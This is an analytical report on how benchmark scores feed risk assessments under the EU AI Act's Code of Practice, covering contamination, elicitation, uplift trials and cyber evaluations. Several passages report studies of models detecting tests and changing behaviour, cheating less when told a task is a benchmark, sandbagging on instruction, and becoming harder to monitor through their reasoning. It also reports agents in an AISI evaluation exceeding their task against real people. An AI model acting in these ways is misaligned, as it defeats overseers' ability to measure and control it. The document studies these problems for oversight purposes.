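All the benchmarks in the basket require a model to read and write. ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins instead. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. It can help design new medicines, but might also help someone design a dangerous biological agent. It would fail MMLU-Pro because it cannot process the text of the questions.

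*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 currently escapes meaningful regulation under the Act. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that used more than 10²³ operations in training and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside this category. Yet Annex XIII specifically mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had biological models in mind.

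The paper appears to give the wrong computation figure for the smallest version of the model. It attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to this version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and reports 771 billion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through that data would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The small version, which anyone can download, therefore probably fails the guidelines' computing criterion as well as the one on language.

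The legal position is also slightly more open than the paper suggests. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that does not meet the usual criteria can still be general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. For ESM3, the question is then whether several tasks within protein science are varied enough. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks to judge generality in future, but it would need biological benchmarks for ESM3.

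Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, or using other laws, such as export controls. Revising the guidelines seems the best first step, because it would not require new legislation and would treat similar models alike. It is much less certain that ESM3 deserves designation. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but their assessment is subjective and lacks experimental evidence, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much danger.

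### The Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule

For signatories whose models already have systemic risk, benchmark scores can reduce the work required. Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security Chapter lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

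The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model. The provider may disregard negligible differences, and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe it has increased.

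A model that qualifies is exempt from external evaluation and the public summary, and its provider does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The provider must still submit a Model Report that explains how both models meet the criteria.

Suppose the provider of the hypothetical model that solved 62% of the network intrusion tasks releases a smaller version that solves 41%. If the smaller version's other relevant cyber scores are no higher and its safeguards are the same, it could qualify for an exemption from external evaluation for cyber offence. But if it can also hold convincing telephone conversations, which the original could not, it might create a new way to manipulate people. In that case, it would still need external evaluation for harmful manipulation.

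The rule sensibly lets qualified evaluators, who are scarce, test new models instead of spending three weeks on a smaller copy of one they have already tested. Flagship models will rarely qualify, because companies release them for their greater capability. A low score alone is not enough, since the other two conditions cover new uses and weaker safeguards.

But the provider chooses the benchmarks, runs them and decides whether a difference is negligible. If the old and new models both score 99% on an easy test, their abilities may still differ greatly. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such a test if it is enforced. Poor elicitation is a greater concern. A provider that fails to bring out the new model's full abilities gets a lower score, which exempts it from the external evaluation most likely to reveal the mistake.

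Another weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having gone through the Code's risk assessment. Small increases could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Five successive gains of one percentage point might each look negligible, but the last model would score five points higher than the first. Signatories must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, but the Code does not say how large it should be.

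The rule is reasonable for smaller or cheaper versions of a model that outsiders have tested thoroughly. It is much harder to justify for a model with a new architecture or training method, because similar scores are then weaker evidence of similar behaviour. For such a model, the AI Office should ask for the test settings and a large sample of outputs before accepting the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped. The new model can stay on the market during that time unless its risks prove unacceptable.

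A separate exemption frees signatories from the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. The Code does not say how to compare the models' capabilities, so a provider could rely on benchmarks here too. An average across general benchmarks would be a poor choice, because a model with a lower average may still be better at something dangerous, such as finding security flaws.

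## How accurately do reported scores show what a model can do?

A reported score can differ from a model's real ability by tens of percentage points, in either direction. The score is too high if the model learned the test questions in training, and too low if the official answers are wrong or the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. A benchmark's ranking of models tends to be more reliable than the scores themselves, but it cannot show whether a model is safe to release.

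Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter sets quality standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Signatories must conduct these evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and must also meet a standard for elicitation.

| Standard | What it means | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible for the test itself | The answer key is wrong |
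| External validity | The result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test | The model recognises the test and changes its behaviour |
| Reproducibility | Other people can repeat the test and get consistent results | The provider does not record the prompt |
| Elicitation | Testers bring out the full range of what the model can do | The model lacks tools that an attacker would give it |

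The Code's glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate rigour, but no single example is compulsory.

### Internal validity: leaked questions and wrong answers

Developers train models on text from the internet, which often includes published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can answer a question from memory, so its score overstates its ability.

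*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the official answer, none of which were in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming tasks in HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

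The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval tasks leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

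ERNIE fell from first place to last after the scores were adjusted for memorised questions. The adjusted scores can understate a model's ability, because it may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, but it can surely solve more than 4% of simple programming tasks. The method can also overstate ability, because it misses questions that a model remembers but does not write out. Despite these limits, the results show that contamination made ERNIE look better than its rivals on these benchmarks.

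Testers can also look for memorised answers by changing the questions. The same study used 89 programming tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks could be harder, which may explain some of the drop.

The best closed models show signs of memorisation too. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to fill in a hidden wrong option in multiple-choice questions. A model usually cannot work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question. All three models guessed the wording correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written ones.

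None of these methods can prove that a model is free of contamination. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable. Prevention therefore matters more. The Code suggests keeping test data out of training and respecting "canary strings", unusual strings of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. A canary string does not help if someone copies the questions to another website without the string.

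Wrong answer keys, by contrast, usually make a capable model look weaker. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668 as they stood, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The corrections raised the accuracy of eight leading models by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points.

The effect was even larger in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average score with tools on the same exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. The experts also audited 152 cases from three other physics benchmarks and attributed only four to model errors and the other 148 to the benchmark or the grading software.

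*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three common faults: ambiguous questions, wrong official answers, and software that rejects a correct answer because of its format. Some official answers, for example, calculated depreciation at a constant rate by subtracting the same amount each year. A €10,000 car that loses 10% of its value each year is worth €8,100 after two years, but an answer key with this error would accept only €8,000.

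When a test measures a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because the provider may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. The Code suggests inspecting outputs in detail, which is therefore especially useful for answers marked wrong, since a reviewer has a good chance of noticing if many of them were correct.

### Internal validity: saturated tests and small samples

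A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It can still show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, which may be enough to justify stronger safeguards, but it cannot show how far the model exceeds that level.

Faulty questions can hide saturation. On the three additional physics benchmarks, the corrections raised scores by an average of 46 points, to between 85% and 95%. The best models had little room left to improve on these benchmarks, although the uncorrected scores had made it seem that they had plenty.

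*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from the few questions that are still difficult and have not leaked. If every leading model solves the same 480 of 500 questions, any comparison between them depends on the other 20. With so few questions, the higher score can easily be due to luck.

The usual way to estimate the effect of luck is a 95% margin of error:

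margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% margin of error for a score is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 50 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the model's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A score of 95% on 198 questions, the number in GPQA-diamond, has a margin of about 3 points. To halve the margin at a given score, testers need four times as many tasks.

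The hypothetical model's score of 31 out of 50 network intrusion tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Professional testers solved 36 of the same tasks, which is 10 percentage points more, but the provider could not safely conclude that the testers would do better than the model on network intrusion in general.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and randomly sampled from the tasks that matter. Ten questions about the same computer program give less information than questions about ten different programs. The margin also leaves out contamination, errors in the answer key and poor elicitation, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. The Code suggests using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size.

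### External validity

An accurate test can still be a poor guide to what a model does in use. The hypothetical network intrusion test, for example, had no defenders. The Code suggests that signatories document the test environment, including how varied it is and how it differs from the real world.

More realistic tests provide better evidence, but they can cause real harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October 2026.

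Realism also matters because models can often tell when they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed family did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose within a few months from near zero to close to that of US models.

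These findings show that models can recognise tests, but not how much this recognition changes their behaviour. A model might behave well because it thinks testers are watching, or badly because it thinks the situation is simulated. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, depending on the setting they believed they were in.

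The effect can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

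At least one recent model seems to cheat less when told that a task is part of a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task designed to tempt models to cheat. When the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, compared with 34% without it. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, but such a large change between two versions suggests that providers should repeat this kind of check for each release.

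Measuring how a model's behaviour changes when it notices a test is more useful than measuring how often it notices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how this affected the results. A provider could run the same test with and without obvious signs that it is artificial, then compare both results with records of real use. Signatories of the Code must monitor their models after release, so they should have some of those records.

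### Reproducibility

A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same questions, code and settings. Small details can change scores a great deal. In the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, a limit on the number of tokens was enough to make DeepSeek-R1 score below a much weaker model.

Benchmarks often lack the materials needed to reproduce their results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 24 leading language model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten involved repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance. If a company runs a test only once, readers can't tell how much the score would vary between runs.

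Under the Code, a signatory can use peer review or a successful repeat by an independent tester to show that a test is reproducible. It can also securely give the AI Office enough of the test data, code and documentation, including details of the computing environment and elicitation, to check a private test without making the questions public.

To check a reported score, outsiders need access to the same version of the model. If the provider has updated or withdrawn the version described in its Model Report, an outsider who gets a different score cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the model has changed. Even a perfect repeat does not guarantee accuracy, because two testers who use the same faulty answer key will make the same mistake.

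### Elicitation and sandbagging

Testers can give a model scaffolding as well as tools, better prompts and more computing time. Scaffolding is software that lets the model plan, act and check its work over many steps. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it remains a key factor in improving what the best systems can do. Testers can also fine-tune a model by training it further for a particular task.

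Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If the scenario involves an experienced criminal group, for example, an afternoon of writing prompts would not be enough. Signatories must also test the model with tools and scaffolding that match what it is likely to have in ordinary use.

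A model that rarely solves a task can still score highly if it gets many attempts and only one has to succeed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its average success rate is 10%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A report therefore needs to specify which figure it gives.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts at the corrected physics questions, but it answered 91.4% of them correctly at least once. If every question had been equally difficult and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been almost 100%. It was lower because the model kept failing some of the same questions. The AI Office therefore cannot reliably calculate one figure from the other, and should ask for both.

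The risk determines whether a model's average success rate or its success in at least one of several attempts matters more. An attacker who can test stolen passwords in private can keep trying until one works, so success in at least one attempt is the better measure. The average is more informative if a single failure would alert the victim.

Weak elicitation can be hard to notice because the result looks like an ordinary low score. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable. But testers cannot rule out a better elicitation method, so a capability score is usually best read as a minimum.

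Sandbagging means deliberately scoring low on a test. In a 2024 study described by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers instructed them to, while maintaining their performance on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities or reach a target score. The study shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so without instructions.

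The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model will sandbag. One way to do this is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. The Code's glossary lists reasoning traces as possible evidence of internal validity, but only if they represent the model's "inner workings" and evaluators can understand them.

That condition is becoming harder to meet. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI found similar signs in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, models increasingly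 solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A reasoning trace with no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is weak evidence that a model did its best. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, since a large jump in its score after a little training may mean that it already had the ability. Those with access to the model's internal activity can look for signs of sandbagging there, but these methods are still experimental.

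### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own names, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the weaknesses of benchmarks. They grouped the problems under nine headings, from poor documentation to risks that nobody has foreseen. Their main criticisms include:

- **Measuring the wrong thing.** One medical model seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to spot the tubes that doctors use to treat them. Without the images that showed tubes, its performance fell by more than 20%.
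- **Confusing safety with ability.** Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.
- **Gaming.** In a 2023 test, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published later.
- **Narrow coverage.** Most benchmarks test English text in a single session, without other people or AI systems.
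- **Commercial pressure.** Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, which gives them little reason to look for faults in the tests.

The review concludes that benchmarks are currently unsuitable as the only or main source of the assurance policymakers want. It calls for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy.

That conclusion is sound, but the review can't show how common these problems are. The researchers started from well-known critical papers, followed their references and citations, and kept only publications mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so their collection will contain few studies that found benchmarks working well.

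Defenders of benchmarks argue that even inaccurate scores can rank models correctly. The best-known evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new image recognition test set by following the original ImageNet benchmark's method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking of language models also changed little when they removed a benchmark.

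*BenchMarker* (2026) gives this argument partial support. It examined up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found, for example, that 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA questions were available online. Neither removing contaminated questions nor removing questions that a model could answer through a shortcut changed the ranking of the models tested. But removing badly written questions changed the ranking more than removing questions at random did.

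Rankings are most reliable when a fault affects all models about equally. They can be wrong when one model has seen far more of the answers than the others, as ERNIE's fall from first to last shows. A correct ranking is still not enough for risk assessment. If every model scores 20 points too low on a test of cyberattack skills, the ranking may be correct even though every provider underestimates the danger.

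### What external evaluators need

Outside testers can find many of these faults, but only if they have enough access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions to versions with and without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Full access to the model's internal activity |
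| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of the safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, and the settings used in deployment | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it may be suitable | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capabilities | An even larger jump, when the release decision depends on the results |

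Fine-tuning a model can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Information about the company's internal tests lets evaluators look for gaps instead of repeating its work. Time lets them adapt their methods, fix bugs and run enough attempts to reduce sampling error. More of one kind of support can't fully make up for a lack of another, because some hidden behaviour is very hard to find without looking inside the model, however much evaluators know about its training.

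The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a strict minimum. Charnock and colleagues found cases in which external evaluators had only a week or less, which is often long enough to find obvious weaknesses but rarely long enough to design a new test. But during a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version the evaluators test may differ from the one it releases.

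The testers also need the right skills. Appendix 3.4 lists qualifications that would indicate this: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep private test questions out of its training data.

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model creates security risks for the provider. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and a version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass on trade secrets. Preparing and supervising access also takes staff time, and long evaluations can delay a release.

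Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. A provider can let evaluators run tests through a controlled interface, which keeps the model's parameters on the provider's servers. It can also use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, or restrict the most sensitive documents to a secure room. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security procedures and to protect confidential information they receive.

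They consider Level 1 the minimum under the Code and Level 2 clearly within reach of the leading companies. Level 2 is the more convincing standard for a major new model. They say it represents the state of the art, which signatories will often need to meet. An outside evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model will often be unable to tell whether a low score on a dangerous task means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

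## What do capability results say about the risk of harm?

A capability result shows what a model can do under test conditions. The risk of harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what obstacles they would face and how much damage they could cause, and benchmarks measure none of these. A very low score can still be strong evidence that a risk is small, because a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the real one. But the best models now pass many of these tests, so their providers must rely more on safeguards and judgement.

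### From a score to a decision

Under the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, signatories take three steps between an evaluation result and a decision to release the model.

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, in which the provider traces the pathways from the model to the harm. For network intrusion, one pathway might start with a criminal group choosing a target and end with a hospital that cannot open its patient records. Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate how likely and severe that harm is. The provider must use state-of-the-art methods, but an estimate in words can be enough.

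Measure 4.1 then requires the provider to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the provider must set measurable systemic risk tiers that refer to the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A hypothetical tier for cyber offence might be "breaks into a defended company network without human help in half of all attempts". Providers may also include propensities or risk estimates in a tier's definition.

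A provider could therefore define every tier by test scores alone, even though it must also estimate the harm. The estimate still matters because the provider must take its whole risk analysis into account and justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give the estimate.

Signatories can still release a model that reaches a tier if their safeguards make the risk acceptable. They describe in advance which safeguards they would need at each tier. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

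The decision must include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier starts at 70% on the 50 network intrusion tasks from the earlier example. The hypothetical model scored 62%. That gap of eight percentage points would be too small, because the margin of error was about 13 points and the score had already risen by 18 points when the provider allowed more tokens.

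### A hypothetical chain from capability to harm

Suppose the same provider wants to estimate how much damage criminals would do if they used its model to break into medium-sized companies. A simple risk model multiplies four quantities:

expected damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

All the figures below are invented.

| Link | Without the model | With the model | Possible evidence |
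|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 200 | 300 | Police records, intelligence, data on the model's users |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 15 | Incident records, tests of how much time the model saves |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | Benchmarks, human uplift studies, tests against defended networks |
| Damage per success | €1 million | €1 million | Insurance claims, past incidents |
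| Expected damage in a year | €40 million | €135 million | All of the above |

Benchmark results mainly help estimate the chance of success, but they aren't enough to determine it. The hypothetical model succeeded in 38% of its individual attempts at the intrusion tasks, but the test networks had no defenders, and real criminals already have tools and skills. The chain depends on the difference between 2% and 3%, which in turn depends on how well people do with and without the model.

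If the model raised only the chance of success, the expected damage would rise from €40 million to €60 million. The expected damage reaches €135 million because more groups try, and each tries more often. A benchmark that shows how quickly and cheaply the model works might give some indication of the number of attempts, but it doesn't measure how many people want to rob companies.

The numbers also depend on who can use the model and what its safeguards prevent. A model available only to a few vetted companies might have the same scores as one that anyone can download, but far fewer criminals would be able to misuse it. In the example, safeguards that prevented 80% of the extra damage would cut it from €95 million to €19 million.

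A failed safeguard can raise the risk while every capability score stays the same. Something like this happened at Anthropic, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons worsened after it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous material.

### When a low score is enough

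The best argument for capability tests is that they can make most of this chain unnecessary. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of 50 simplified intrusion tasks, with good tools and no defenders, and fails them all. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a model never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, here 6%. The model should do even worse against a defended network. Even without knowing how many criminals there are, the provider can then conclude that the model would add little to this kind of attack.

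The conclusion depends on three conditions. The test must be easier than the crime. The testers must have brought out the model's full ability, since the measurement errors described earlier can hide a dangerous skill. The tasks must also cover the other ways the model could help a criminal. A model that cannot break into a network might still write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

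Capability tests are also easy enough to repeat on every version of a model that signatories can plot a trend. They need these trends because their frameworks must include estimates of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. An uplift study that takes two months and 150 volunteers could not be repeated for each version.

A high score on a capability evaluation means that the provider can no longer rule out the risk on this evidence, but it does not show that harm is likely.

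### Do high scores translate into help for people?

The largest public experiment on this question in a biology laboratory found a much smaller effect than one would expect from the models' benchmark scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

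The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
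| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference on the core tasks between people with and without access to the models was not statistically significant. On cell culture, it was significant only among people who attended regularly. The researchers combined results across the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with access also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

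So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a moderate one.

Part of the gap probably exists because experts write the benchmark questions. They know the right terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

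*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a design closer to the benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did coding and agentic tasks. The questions and tasks came from eight test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam. Such a study can show whether beginners get good answers from a model but not whether they could carry out the procedure, so a provider should not present uplift on written tasks as uplift in the laboratory.

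Neither study is a reliable guide to the newest models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The 2025 trial is evidence that benchmark scores can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that today's models are harmless.

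### Claude Mythos Preview and cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking comes mostly from tests of models working alone. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so in April 2026 it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on benchmarks, counts of software flaws and companies' reports, but not on any randomised experiment with human attackers.

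A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw in a program and developing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

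Newer and harder benchmarks showed a large difference between the two models. Some sceptics had concluded that the models were about equally good, but they relied partly on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks so easy that they could not distinguish the two.

Capability tests are good at producing this kind of result. It is also a warning about safety margins, because a provider that expected its next model to follow the trend could have reached a risk tier seven months sooner than it had forecast. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties the margin must account for.

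The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget.

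The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data transfer program, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is very good at finding flaws, but that its practical advantage over earlier models may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. All the benchmarks for finding flaws in source code had become too easy to settle the question.

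The benchmarks also don't show how Claude Mythos Preview would do against a well-protected company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all of its attempts. However, Quinn reported on the technology news site DIGIT that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

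The surge in discovered flaws also came from people who were trying to fix them. Criminals would have done damage with the same skill, so the risk depended heavily on who had the model first and how quickly companies could install fixes. The Code lists this balance between offence and defence as a source of risk, but a provider cannot determine it from a test score.

### When the model passes the tests

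Testers struggle to rule out a risk once they run out of tasks that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone.

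METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic provided a little further evidence. The judgement is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence than a clear failure on a test would be, because it relies on the trend continuing and on information from the developer.

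The same problem affects a company's whole argument for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether misaligned models, those with aims their developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. Its argument has eight main claims. Capability tests mainly support the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Evidence about propensities and safeguards is needed for others, such as the claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment most likely to exist.

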